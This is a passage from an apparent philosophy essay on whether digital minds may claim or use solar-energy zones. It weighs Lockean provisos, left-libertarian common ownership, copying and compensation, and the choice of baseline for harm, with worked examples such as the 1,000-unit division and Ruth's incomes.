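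Hillel Steiner had already pointed out, in the 1970s, how hard it is to say who should receive compensation and how much. If the digital minds paid the humans alive when they claimed the zone, the money would go to people who might never have benefited from it. The people who would have used the zone fifty years later can't bargain now. A trust fund could hold the money for them, but its size would depend on a guess about what human engineers would have managed. How large a fair share should be is a further question, which people who think resources belong to everyone try to answer directly.

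Even a correct formula would leave open who applies it. *The Lockean Enough-and-as-Good Proviso* (2012) argues that Lockeans have not shown how people can follow the proviso without being subject to one another's arbitrary will, which the proviso is supposed to prevent. This would be a serious problem for humans if the digital minds both controlled the zone and decided whether their own payments were enough.

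### Resources that open access ruins

Schmidtz argues that the proviso can require appropriation as well as limit it. If anybody may graze animals on a pasture, each herder gains by adding another cow, and together they destroy the grass. Leaving a scarce resource open to all therefore fails to leave enough and as good for others. Somebody has to take it out of the commons and look after it, and this becomes more urgent as the resource gets scarcer.

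Whether Schmidtz's argument helps digital minds depends on what they claim. Sunlight that nobody collects is lost, but collecting it today doesn't reduce the amount the Sun sends tomorrow, so an open zone would not wear out as a pasture does. The argument applies better to ore in an asteroid, or to a region that careless operators could fill with wreckage. Even there it shows only that someone should control access. Digital minds would need another argument for why it should be them, since humans, or the two groups together, might protect the resource equally well.

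Makovi, though sympathetic to private property, points out that Schmidtz's argument works only over time. At the moment of appropriation the supply is fixed, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to everyone else. It takes time for good management to leave more than there would otherwise have been, and even then there is more for latecomers only if the owner sells to them or lets them in. According to Makovi, Preston Werner has used Nozick's historical shadow against Schmidtz. The shadow would help because it limits what an owner may do with a resource once others need it, even if ownership was the only way to save it.

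Makovi's own objection is that the proviso defeats itself. People need property rules only when something is scarce, but then anyone who takes some can't leave enough for others. When it is abundant, people can satisfy the proviso, but it has no effect. This fits the two cases here, since the proviso restricts nothing in the plenty case and, read literally, forbids the claim in the first-claim case.

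A claimant who can't leave enough of a resource for others might satisfy the proviso by compensating them with something else of equal value. Makovi rejects this too, partly because nobody can compare the satisfactions of different people. That would be a strong objection to a rule that weighed a human's loss against a digital mind's gain, but the proviso only requires comparing how one human fares with and without the claim. It is harder to answer Murray Rothbard, who thought there was no way to measure when somebody is worse off at all.

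### A model with two households

Kogelmann and Ogden tried to settle by economics how strict the proviso should be. They imagine two households, A and B, and a fixed quantity of unowned land. There are two goods. The first, *x*, is like wild apples, and the second, *y*, is like the produce of advanced farming. With *L* for land and *l* for labor, output is

*x* = min(*L*, *l*)  and  *y* = γᵗ · min(*L*, *l*), with γ > 1,

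where *t* is the number of periods in which someone has invested in the land. If γ is 2, then land that has had three periods of investment yields eight times as much *y* for the same work, and no more *x*. Investing in unowned land also makes it the investor's property. At the start A can invest at no cost, while B finds it too expensive to invest at all. In each later period the household with the advantage keeps it with probability *p* and otherwise loses it to the other. The households can work for each other and trade goods and land at market prices.

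Kogelmann and Ogden then compare two rules. Under the "right libertarian" rule, a household may claim any unowned land, so A takes everything in the first period. Under the "left libertarian" rule, no household may claim more than half. The unlimited rule produces more investment and output and is better for A, but whether it satisfies the proviso depends on how B does.

With two periods, B does better under the unlimited rule if and only if investment improves land enough (a high γ) or the advantage is persistent enough (a high *p*). If B never gains the ability to invest, the half that A leaves under the limited rule is useless to B, who would do better buying improved land from A. If B does gain the ability, B can get unimproved land for free under the limited rule or buy improved land under the unlimited one, and which is better depends on γ. With many periods, the unlimited rule eventually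 makes both households better off for any γ and *p*, although B may be worse off for a while. Making A pay B for any land above half doesn't change this. A responds by claiming less, which reduces early investment, and after enough periods B would have been better off without the payments.

The result matters for Arthur's proposal because it suggests that compensation could harm the people it is meant to help. It also seems to favor a first claim by digital minds, if we read A as digital minds who can build near the Sun now and B as humans who can't. Kogelmann and Ogden don't discuss such a case, but they say that B could be a household not yet born in the first period.

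There are several reasons not to rely on this reading. In the model, wages fall along with prices, so cheaper goods don't help a household that owns no land, and B gains only through access to improved land. Humans might have little to buy that access with if digital minds could do the same work using less energy. The model also assumes a fixed population, but here A would be a household that could multiply a thousandfold and use up the extra output itself. If the owners of the zone refused to sell, as in the exclusion case, improvements to it wouldn't benefit humans.

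In the long run, a household can lose for three generations and gain in the fourth, but the members who lost are dead by then, so the later gain doesn't satisfy a proviso that protects each person. Both rules also let people turn land into private property, so comparing them doesn't show that B does better than if the land had stayed open for everyone to use. Kogelmann and Ogden say that their model doesn't address the view that everyone should own some part of the world, and that they are unsure what it implies for those who mainly object to domination.

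### Enough to pursue projects

In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Fabian Wendt proposes a proviso that depends less on what would otherwise have happened. He argues that there should be private property because people need things they can count on in order to pursue projects. But people without enough resources can't pursue projects, so anyone who defends property for this reason should also require that the system of property leave everyone with enough.

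This condition applies to the practice of property as a whole rather than to single appropriations. It does not require that anything remain unclaimed, because people can get what they need by trade or gift. It holds only if everyone can have enough without undermining the point of having property, and Wendt admits that people will disagree about when that is possible.

Under this proviso, humans would usually have no complaint in either the plenty case or the first-claim case. They would lose a large future gain in the first-claim case but would still have enough. If some humans did not have enough, all participants in the system would share the duty to help them, including digital minds that had not claimed a zone. Digital minds with projects would presumably also be entitled to enough. Each would need very little, but a billion new copies would together need a great deal, so the sufficiency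 proviso, like the strict one, needs some rule about who provides for copies.

*The tenuous foundations of the sufficiency proviso* replies that Wendt's argument fails as it stands. One step that looks vulnerable is the inference from the value of pursuing projects to a requirement that everyone have the means to do so. A libertarian could hold that the value of projects gives people a reason not to take one another's things, but deny that it gives anyone a duty to supply others with the means to pursue projects.

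Van der Vossen also thinks that trade can substitute for leaving land open, but his test is whether latecomers depend on anybody's will. He argues that when many employers compete, no single one can stop a newcomer from acquiring property. In Spafford's counterexample, X and Y own everything, and Z can acquire property only by working for one of them. If both would hire her, she depends on neither. But if X decides not to, Z depends on Y alone, and then Y's holdings violate the proviso. So whether Y can own anything depends on what X decides, which is the kind of dependence the proviso should rule out. With more employers, the same problem arises for an earlier owner. Spafford concludes that appropriators must leave some resources unclaimed.

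If humans had to buy access to the zone from digital minds, they could also in effect depend on a single seller, even if the market looked competitive. A thousand sellers who are copies of one mind, with the same aims and information, may all make the same decision.

### Using a resource without owning it

Digital minds could try to avoid all these conditions by filling the zone with collectors and gathering the light without claiming to own anything or telling anyone else to keep out. Hart's race for the banknote seems to allow this, but the reason for having a proviso may not. Owners have to leave enough for others because they remove something others could use. Users who claim nothing can do this too, by destroying a resource, degrading it, overusing it or blocking access to it. If the duty comes from removing the resource, it shouldn't matter whether whoever removes it also claims to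 own it.

Locke's own example supports this. A man drinks from a river without claiming it, and he injures no one because plenty of water remains. If he had drunk it dry, it would be odd to defend him on the grounds that he never claimed the river.

Filling the only good zone with collectors would then have to be justified in the same way as a claim to own it. The digital minds would have to leave room for humans, move out when humans arrived, or pay them. They would also owe the farmers something in the shading case, even though nobody had claimed to own the sunlight.

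Extending the proviso from claims to use works badly with the strict version. If nobody may use a thing unless as much remains for everyone who comes later, then nobody may burn a lump of coal or eat the last acorns, even to avoid starving. The argument that invalidated every earlier claim would also invalidate every earlier use. The extension is easier to accept with the weak proviso and compensation, since users may then take scarce things if they make up for the loss. It would also apply to humans, so any who reached a zone first and crowded it with their own collectors would owe something to the digital minds who came later.

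## The view that unowned resources belong to everyone, and the share digital minds would get

The Lockean proviso lets digital minds claim an unused zone as long as nobody ends up worse off. In another tradition, everyone has a stake in the zone before anybody claims it. Nobody made the sunlight there, so nobody starts with a better claim to it, and whoever takes more than a fair share takes from the rest. Digital minds could then owe humans part of the zone's value even if trade had already made every human richer. How much they owe depends on what each stake consists of and how many beings hold one, and that number grows with each new copy if digital minds hold stakes too.

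### Belonging to everyone without having an owner

Many recent defenders of this view are left-libertarians. They agree with Rothbard and Narveson that people own themselves, but think natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, explain how a thing can belong to everyone while nobody owns it. Driving someone's car requires the owner's consent, but anyone may use or claim a natural resource without asking. They must then compensate whoever is left with less than their share. Digital minds could therefore move into the zone without human permission, but would owe the same compensation.

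No human made the land, the air or the minerals, so it seems plausible that everyone has an equal claim to the chance to use them. Narveson calls common and equal ownership of the Earth untenable and denies that people's freedom to exploit it entitles anyone to a share. In the Liberty Fund exchange, Vallentyne replies that several sets of rights, some egalitarian and some not, are compatible with equal freedom from interference, and that "all the hard work" lies in justifying one of them.

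A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) leaves it to egalitarians to show that people have a natural right to the earth. Cohen had accused Nozick of a "blithe assumption" that the earth starts out unowned, and the contributor answers that there is nothing irresponsible about starting without a belief in such a right. That seems fair, but Vallentyne, in his reply to Feser, puts the same burden of justification on first claimants.

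Fried (2004) objects in *Left-Libertarianism* that left-libertarians present their egalitarian results as happening to follow from their libertarian commitments, when the results seem to depend on a prior attachment to equality. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka reply in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* that they hold two independent principles. They say that people own themselves because they direct their own lives, and that natural resources should be governed by an egalitarian rule because they have no moral standing and nobody made them. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that a libertarian can drop the second principle without contradicting the first.

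### Equal shares of value

Hillel Steiner's version gives everyone an equal share of the value of natural resources. Someone may claim an unowned resource if she pays the others their per capita share of its competitive value, the price that supply and demand would set. Suppose there are three owners, and one claims a zone that would rent for 90 units of energy a year. She pays each of the other two 30 units a year and keeps the zone, plus anything she gets from it beyond the rent. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* applies the idea to countries, which would pay a global fund rent for the unimproved natural resources they have appropriated. If the fund pays everyone equally, someone who claims an average share owes nothing overall.

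Because digital minds can get so much out of energy, they would bid a great deal for it, and the payments to humans would rise with the bids. But humans would have to pay the same prices for the resources they held themselves. A farmer whose sunny valley was worth little to other farmers but a fortune to digital minds might owe more than she received and have to sell.

The best objection to equal shares comes from egalitarians. *Natural Resources* disputes the idea that everyone has a birthright to an equal share of the benefits of the world's resources because nobody created them, and argues that egalitarians should adopt a more complex position. It is hard to see why equality should apply only to things that nobody made. If two people receive the same amount of sunlight, but one has a thousand collectors and the other is too ill to build any, the equal share does little for the second.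 Humans near the Sun would be in a position like the second person's, at least for the first fifty years, although under Steiner's rule they could receive rent instead of collecting the light themselves.

### Equal opportunity for well-being

Michael Otsuka's version tries to correct for such differences. According to *Review of “Libertarianism Without Inequality” from 2005* (Widerquist, 2005), Otsuka allows people to appropriate resources only if they leave others able to acquire an equally advantageous share. He measures advantage by opportunity for welfare, so someone who needs more land to live equally well may claim more. On an island with one able-bodied and one disabled inhabitant, the disabled inhabitant could own enough land that the other would choose to work for her in return for food. He would still own himself, because nobody would force him to work.

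Mises Review objects that the rule would require giving property to a blind quadriplegic with a gloomy temperament until he was, as far as possible, as happy as everyone else. Crooked Timber points out that because the rule is comparative, people would have to check before appropriating anything whether doing so would give them more opportunity for welfare than fairness allows. This is hard to reconcile with the libertarian hope that people can acquire things without first getting permission.

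The first objection becomes more serious when somebody can design the claimants. A firm that built digital minds that were very hard to please would win them a larger share than a firm that built contented ones. The mind Shulman and Bostrom imagine, which only wants there to be at least fourteen stars, would get no share. Otsuka could reply that a firm that chooses to make minds that are hard to please should provide for them itself, which seems right. But then shares would have to depend on who caused a need as well as how large it is.

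### Joint ownership and the veto

A stronger view holds that everyone jointly owns natural resources, so nobody may use them without collective consent. Cohen (1986), in *Self-ownership, world-ownership, and equality*, explored this with the example of Able and Infirm, who each own themselves and jointly own the land. Able can farm, but Infirm can't work at all. Able needs Infirm's consent to plant anything, so Infirm can demand a good part of the harvest. Able's talent doesn't get him a larger share, because he would starve without Infirm's consent just as Infirm would starve without his work.

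If digital minds are Able and humans are Infirm, humans benefit greatly from the zone, because the digital minds need human consent for every collector, even though humans can't build there themselves for fifty years.

Under joint ownership, Able owns himself but can't do anything without permission. According to *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, Cohen held that both joint ownership and capitalism make self-ownership merely formal. A worker with no property also owns himself, but he needs someone else's consent to earn a living. So Nozick's followers can't use this objection against joint ownership without accepting that it applies to capitalism too. This is a good reply to Nozick, but it gives us little reason to favor joint ownership.

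Steiner and Vallentyne add that nobody can get the consent of people who aren't alive yet, so if the owners include everyone who will ever live, nobody would be allowed even to eat. A majority vote among the living would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the veto that protected humans. As Shulman and Bostrom note, democratic principles would give digital minds control of the whole system of property once they greatly outnumbered humans.

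### Basic needs and uncompensated exclusion

In *On Global Justice* (2012), Mathias Risse defends a weaker kind of common ownership. In his view, humanity owns the earth in roughly the way an audience has the use of a theater, where everyone may find a seat but nobody owns a fraction of the building. Each co-owner must have an equal opportunity to satisfy basic needs from the common resources, but beyond that, holdings may be very unequal. This resembles Wendt's sufficiency proviso, but Risse derives it from common ownership, not from the purpose of property.

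This version protects humans only from destitution. Digital minds could claim everything in the solar system except the Earth, and if humans could still feed and house themselves, they would have no complaint as co-owners. It seems odd to call people owners of something when others can take nearly all of it and owe them nothing. Risse can answer that common ownership matters morally because it lets people meet their basic needs, and that nobody has shown why a comfortable person should have a right to more.

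Thomas Pogge, who comes closest to the question of harm, argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich people harm the world's poor and do not merely fail to help them. One of his reasons is that the rich use most of the world's natural resources and exclude the poor from the benefits without compensation. He proposes a Global Resources Dividend, under which governments would pay an anti-poverty fund part of the value of the resources they use or sell. By the same reasoning, digital minds that kept humans out of the zone and paid them nothing would harm them.

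Pogge's charge seems to assume what it has to prove. Excluding someone from a resource without compensation harms her only if she had a prior claim to it or if the exclusion leaves her worse off than she should have been, and Narveson would deny that either is true. Pogge can reply that he is writing about people in severe poverty, whose condition is hard to justify under any account of how property arises. But that reply would cover only humans who were badly off, and those who miss out on the zone in the first-claim case may be richer than anyone alive today.

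### Whether digital minds are co-owners

Left-libertarians have mostly written about human claimants, but their main premise, that no one made natural resources such as sunlight, applies equally well to digital minds. Locke's version, in which God gave the earth to humankind, might leave digital minds out. To keep their examples simple, Steiner and Vallentyne assume that people "pop into existence" as adults, which is a fair description of copied software.

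Which digital minds get a share depends on what rights are for. On one theory, rights protect choices, so only beings that can choose have them. A digital mind that could plan and bargain would get a share, but one that only felt pleasure and pain would not, and neither would a small child. On another theory, rights protect interests, and both kinds of digital mind would get a share. On Vallentyne's own view, rights protect choices first, and then the interests of beings that can't choose. If having interests is enough for a share, it's hard to exclude animals, and an equal division would have to include billions of chickens even if there were no digital minds. So a defender of equal shares may already need a reason to give different beings different amounts.

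Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against two principles. The first is that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they run on different materials. The second is that this also holds if they came into existence in different ways. These principles rule out denying a conscious digital mind a share because it is made of silicon or because somebody copied it. They can't be used to determine whether any digital mind is conscious.

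Equal status is also compatible with unequal treatment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are easy to copy. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

Someone might instead defend favoring humans by arguing that states give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and perhaps a species may do the same. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans in this way would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also observe that a privilege based on social ties would include digital minds who work among us as administrators or advisers, and who may be closer to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

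### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose there are 1,000 units of an unowned resource, 10 humans and 90 digital minds. Each unit gives a human 1 unit of well-being and a digital mind 10. If they all co-own the resource, the division differs greatly between versions of the view.

Equal shares give everyone 10 units, so the humans get 100 in all. Equal well-being gives the humans much more, because they need more to reach the same level. If *w* is the well-being that each individual reaches, each human needs *w* units and each digital mind needs *w*/10, so

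10*w* + 90(*w*/10) = 19*w* = 1,000,

which makes *w* about 52.6 and the humans' total about 526 units. (This equalizes well-being itself, where Otsuka would equalize the opportunity for it.) A rule that aims only at the greatest total well-being gives the digital minds everything. A rule in the spirit of Risse's might guarantee each human 5 units, 50 in all, and leave the rest to the digital minds.

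Now suppose that each digital mind makes one copy of itself, so that there are 180.

| Rule | Humans' total, 90 digital minds | Humans' total, 180 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | about 53 |
| Equal well-being | about 526 | about 357 |
| Greatest total well-being | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units guaranteed to each human | 50 | 50 |

Copying nearly halves what humans get under equal shares. Under equal well-being it reduces their share by about a third, and they would fall to 100 units only once there were 900 digital minds. Greater efficiency in digital minds raises the human share under equal well-being. If the 90 digital minds got 100 times as much well-being from a unit as humans do, humans would get about 917 units, since the digital minds would need so little. So super-beneficiaries threaten human shares mainly on views that add up well-being, while easy copying threatens them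 on views that count individuals.

With 90 digital minds, the greatest possible total is 10,000 units of well-being. The guarantee reduces the total only to 9,550, while equal well-being reduces it to about 5,260. A utilitarian who thinks some other view may be right could therefore accept the guarantee without giving up much total well-being.

The humans' guarantee is safe from copying only because the digital minds have no guarantee of their own. If 5 units meet a human's basic needs, half a unit might meet a digital mind's, and digital minds could claim that much as co-owners. The 950 units left after the humans' 50 would then be enough for at most 1,900 digital minds, so any further copying would leave too little to meet everyone's needs.

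Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If fast-copying digital minds are entitled to it, the money could soon run out. An equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment that went wherever it did the most good would buy a year of life for a digital mind before it bought a day of life for a human. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that fairness needn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people think this is unfair discrimination. That argument justifies giving a human ten times what a digital mind gets, but it doesn't help once there are too many claimants to pay even at those rates.

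### Who provides for the copies

Steiner and Vallentyne treat newcomers differently depending on how they arrive. If people come into existence through natural forces, everyone's share shrinks. In their example, ten people hold resources worth 90 units, 9 each. When twenty more arrive, a fair share falls to 3, and the first ten must give up the excess or pay compensation.

If somebody chose to create the newcomer, the creator must provide the newcomer's share. Suppose two people hold 30 units each, and one of them creates a third person. His decision doesn't reduce what the other person was entitled to, so the three aren't each entitled to 20. The newcomer has the same right to an initial share as everyone else, so the creator must hand over all 30 of his units.

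In the division above, the humans would then keep their 100 units when the digital minds doubled. Each digital mind would pass its 10 units to its copy and have nothing left, unless the copy chose to share. But Steiner and Vallentyne also hold that if a maker can't provide a newcomer's share, everyone else has to. A digital mind that holds 10 units and makes three copies owes them 30, so the others, including the humans, would have to provide the missing 20. The rule therefore protects the humans' shares only if something stops digital minds from making copies they can't provide for.

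Shulman and Bostrom suggest ways of doing that. They imagine humans who could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit how fast people could reproduce, because welfare systems would otherwise soon go bankrupt. They might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or hand out permits by quota. If humans could copy themselves as adults, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. If we would accept such rules for humans with these powers, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds. The bond fits Steiner and Vallentyne's rule well, because whoever creates a mind must show in advance that its share exists. The bond requirement would have to apply to firms too, since they may make most of the copies.

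One could also avoid the problem by counting owners differently. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the 90 digital minds were 90 instances of a single person, there would be 11 owners, and the humans would get about 909 units. This is most plausible just after copying and becomes less so as the copies become more different. Another option is to give each group 500 units, so that copying would take nothing from humans. Axel Gosseries tentatively proposed something similar for generations of different sizes. Steiner and Vallentyne reject it because they think people owe justice to one another as individuals. In this case, each human would get 50 units and each digital mind fewer than 6, only because the humans belong to a smaller group.

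### The 99.99 to 0.01 compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies without trying to settle who owns what: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, they say, it may be more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. They therefore think it is worth giving up some chance of either extreme for a better chance of the compromise, as insurance against moral error, out of respect for different moral views, or to avoid a fight.

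The 90% figure is the weak point. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach it, and suggests that they assume extra resources do little for people who are already very well off. Bostrom had earlier doubted that assumption, because people in such a world might have found new and expensive ways to live extremely well.

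The size of the total makes the claim easier to believe, because the compromise is generous only when there is an enormous amount to share. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so 0.01% of the Sun's light is more than 200,000 times what reaches the Earth now. But 0.01% of the 1,000 units above is a tenth of a unit shared among ten humans, far below what they need.

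The compromise can also give humans less than their equal share. If there are eight billion humans, their equal share would fall to 0.01% only once there were about 80 trillion digital minds. Until then, humans would get less under the compromise than under equal shares, and after that they would get more. Since the compromise is a bargain that both sides might find attractive beforehand, it doesn't show that humans are entitled to 0.01% or that digital minds are entitled to the rest.

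Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum levels for humans, the more modest ones being easier to defend. They proposed that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe if no extraterrestrials have a claim to them, and that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of the share in the compromise, while 10% is a thousand times that share. They also warned that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly outgrow a society without access and leave it powerless, which is a reason to agree on a division before anyone has a decisive lead.

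Keeping to the agreement might be harder than making it, since humans would be a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of flourishing digital minds who want to uphold it. They admit that designing people to consent to an arrangement may be objectionable in itself, as many would object to parents doing this to their children through genetic engineering. But they note that whoever builds a digital mind may have to give it some preferences, so there may be no neutral default.

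### If humans claim everything first

The view should also give an acceptable answer when the parties change places. Suppose that humans claim the whole solar system before any digital minds exist, and digital minds appear fifty years later and find nothing left. On Rothbard's or Feser's view, the humans have wronged nobody, though Rothbard would let them keep only what they had put to use. If resources belong to everyone, the humans have done nothing wrong by claiming everything at the start, since there was nobody else to share it with. But according to Steiner and Vallentyne, once the newcomers arrive, anyone who holds more than a fair share of natural resources must give up the excess or pay for it. The humans would do wrong by refusing, whether or not the digital minds had any rights when the humans made their claim.

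It is unclear whether beings who don't exist yet have rights. On the theory that rights protect choices, they have none. Steiner and Vallentyne find it hard to accept that this is true in every case. If someone sets a time bomb today that will kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow, he seems to wrong her, even though she had no rights when he set it. Claiming a resource and using it up would be more like setting the bomb than only fencing the resource off would be, because nobody could give back a resource that was gone.

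Digital minds will exist only if somebody makes them, which gives humans one advantage. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that nobody has a duty of justice to create anyone, however good the life would be. If humans claim everything and never build a digital mind, they harm no digital minds. If a firm builds some, the firm owes them their shares first, and other humans owe only what the firm can't provide. The same rule protects digital minds from a human population boom. It doesn't help a digital mind whose maker goes bankrupt if other humans then say that everything was already taken.

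How much humans owe also depends on what they already have. Steiner and Vallentyne describe two people on separate islands, one with better natural resources. A stream carries 100 fish past the better island to the other, and both people agree that 100 fish would exactly offset the difference. They argue that the person upstream may not take even half the fish, since everyone has an equal claim to the overall benefits of nature. In the first-claim case, humans are on the better island if they hold the whole Earth and digital minds hold none of it. The zone near the Sun could then compensate digital minds, as the fish compensate the person downstream. Digital minds might claim the whole zone and still have less than an equal share, in which case they would be taking nothing from humans.

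A strict equal division is also hard to follow when the number of future claimants has no clear limit. Steiner and Vallentyne assume a finite and known number of people, so each can work out how much oil she may burn. If trillions of digital minds may one day exist, each person's share of anything that runs out is close to nothing, and humans alive now would have to leave almost all of it for later generations. Sunlight is easier to share, since it doesn't run out the way oil does. Mazor, in *On Environmental Justice, Part II*, rejects a strict equal division of natural resources between generations. He defends a non-absolute version, which combines respect for each person's separate claims with concern for the collective good. Such a division could let humans use what they need now and still forbid them to keep the whole solar system from those who come later. The same would be true of digital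 minds if they arrived first.

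## Worse off compared with what

Whether a claim to the zone near the Sun harms humans depends on the baseline, and an invented example shows how much.

Ruth is twenty and has an income of 10 units a year. If nobody ever built digital minds, her income at seventy would be 12, and humans would just have begun to use the unowned zone. But people do build them, and almost everything becomes cheaper. The digital minds claim the zone and shut humans out, and Ruth's income at seventy is 20. If they had done everything else the same but left the zone open, it would have been 30. If humans and digital minds had divided all natural resources equally, she could have rented out her share and had an income of 60.

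We could compare Ruth's 20 units with what she had just before the claim. We could also compare them with what she would have had if the claimant had never existed, which for now means a world without digital minds, or if digital minds had existed but the zone had stayed open to everyone. Another comparison is with what she would have had if somebody else had claimed the zone. For example, a second group of digital minds might also have shut humans out, but run the zone less well and left Ruth with 18. Or we could compare her 20 units with what she would have under a fair division, in which everyone has the share of natural resources that justice gives them. We get the figure of 60 by assuming that a fair share is an equal one.

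| Baseline | Ruth's income on that baseline | Effect of the claim, which leaves her with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Her position before the claim | 10 | 10 better off |
| The claimant never existed | 12 | 8 better off |
| The zone stays open to all | 30 | 10 worse off |
| A rival claims the zone | 18 | 2 better off |
| Equal division | 60 | 40 worse off |

If digital minds had to compensate her for her loss, they would owe her nothing on three of these baselines, 10 units a year on another, and 40 on the last.

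A person's position before the claim is the easiest baseline to measure, but it is a poor guide to harm. A drug that stops a child growing harms her, even though she is as tall as she was the day before. Someone who thinks a first claim harms nobody could reply that the child has a right over her own body, while Ruth has no right to the zone. That may be true, but then the argument relies on who has which rights, and comparing Ruth's income before and after the claim adds nothing to it.

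Equal division has a different problem. It describes what ought to happen, so Ruth can have less than her due for reasons other than this claim. Even with the zone open, she would have had only 30 units, so the claim accounts for 10 of the 40 she is missing. The rest comes from how people have divided everything else.

The open zone seems the natural baseline, since it differs from what happened only in the claim. But the figure of 30 assumes that digital minds would have built as much without the right to keep others out. If they would have built much less, Ruth might have had only 15 with the zone open, and the claim would have left her 5 units better off. People who agree on the baseline may therefore still disagree about whether the claim harmed her, because they disagree about how much digital minds would have built without that right.

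The baseline for Nozick's weak proviso is also unclear. Cohen takes Nozick to ask how people would have fared if the particular thing had stayed in general use, which sets Ruth's baseline at 30. Spafford, who admits that the text is ambiguous, takes him to ask how they would have fared if nobody had ever appropriated anything. Ruth might then have had 1 unit, and hardly any claim could leave her worse off than that. Spafford's reading seems closer to what Nozick had in mind, since Nozick thought owners would violate the proviso only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island.

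### The loser might have claimed it first

Cohen argued that even on his more demanding reading, Nozick considers too few alternatives. He imagined two people, A and B, who own themselves and live off land that is open to both. A gets *m* bushels of wheat a year and B gets *n*. Then A claims all the land, or so much of it that B can't live off the rest, and offers B a wage of *n* + *p* bushels to work on it. B has to accept. A organizes the work well, so output rises and A gets *m* + *q*, where *q* is greater than *p* and *p* is at least zero. If each started with 10 bushels, for example, B might now get 11 and A 19. Nozick's proviso allows the claim, because B gets no less wheat than if the land had stayed open.

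Suppose B could have organized the work just as well and had claimed the land instead. B would then have had 19 bushels and A 11. The proviso lets A keep the larger amount only because A acted first, and Cohen asks why B should have to accept "first come, first served". B may have held back out of consideration for A, and then A benefits from being more ruthless.

If B is the better organizer, B might have had 24 bushels and A 20 under B's management. A's claim still satisfies the proviso, so A may keep B off the land even though this leaves both of them poorer than they would be with B in charge. In another version, only B can organize anything. A claims the land, pays B 11 bushels to plan the work as well as do it, and keeps 19 without having contributed anything except the claim.

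All these comparisons count only wheat. Cohen leaves out what B loses by working under A's orders, though he finds it extraordinary that libertarians tend to neglect this when they care so much about people being in charge of their own lives. We also can't tell from Ruth's 20 units whether she could stop the digital minds from cutting them to 15.

With digital minds as A and humans as B, the argument matters most if humans could have claimed the zone. Suppose they would have claimed it by treaty and rented it to digital minds, which would have given Ruth 40 units. Compared with that, the digital minds' claim leaves her 20 units worse off. It doesn't matter that humans couldn't have built the collectors, since in Cohen's last version A gets rich from land that only B knows how to manage. Rothbard would object that signing a treaty doesn't make anyone the owner of a zone, because the first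 owner has to put it to use.

Cohen also considers a case where B couldn't have raised output at all. If B had claimed the land, each of them would still have had 10 bushels, so B can't complain of having missed the chance to claim it. Cohen thinks A's claim could then be justified, but only if A and B didn't jointly own the land from the start. If they did, B could have refused permission and bargained for more than 11 bushels. So Cohen's argument doesn't help humans who couldn't have gained anything from the zone, even by renting it out, unless they were already joint owners of it.

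If humans had claimed the zone first, digital minds could have made the same argument, that they would have done better by claiming it themselves. Almost every claim leaves somebody who would rather have made it, so a proviso that counted this as harm would forbid almost every claim.

Cohen accepts this and thinks we should also ask how B would have done if the two had run the land together under socialist rules, or divided it equally. He would leave out only arbitrary alternatives, such as making everyone the slave of the tallest person. Somebody will always do better under one of the remaining alternatives, so probably no economic system could satisfy a proviso this strong. He concludes that we should stop testing economic systems this way.

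One replacement he considers is John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off group under each system, even if these are different people. Suppose Ruth's 20 units put her among the worst off, and opening the zone would have given her 30 but left some digital minds with the equivalent of 15. The difference principle would then favor keeping the zone closed, although Ruth would have gained from opening it.

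### A world without the claimant

Spafford keeps the proviso, and in his version a claim must leave nobody worse off than they would be in the closest possible world where the claimant never existed. He defends this baseline with an account of responsibility. Suppose B pours a bucket of sand into H's house while O looks on and doesn't help clean up. H would have been better off if either of them had acted differently, but we blame B for the sand. Spafford says this is because H would still have had sand in the house if O had never existed, but not if B had never existed.

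He considers comparing the claim instead with a world in which the claimant exists but does nothing. Suppose someone carries O into a doorway against her will. A fire starts, O stays where she is, and H, who can't get past her, is burned. O did nothing, so by this comparison she didn't harm H. But if O had never existed, the doorway would have been clear. The same could be true of digital minds that declined to move their collectors after the collectors had drifted into the only route to the zone.

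*Social Anarchism*, the opening chapter of Spafford's book, adds that the comparison must assume everyone respects the claim. Spafford thinks a claim has no physical effects of its own, so the comparison should look at how people would fare if they did what the claim requires.

The chapter gives the example of someone who arrives first on a planet and claims all of it. Later arrivals ignore her and use whatever they like, so they lose nothing. If we asked only how people would actually behave, her claim would pass because nobody obeyed it. Similarly, the digital minds' claim would not become legitimate because humans slipped past them and collected light in the zone anyway. We have to ask how Ruth would do if she kept out. The first-claim case and the exclusion case therefore get the same verdict, because in both we imagine humans who stay away.

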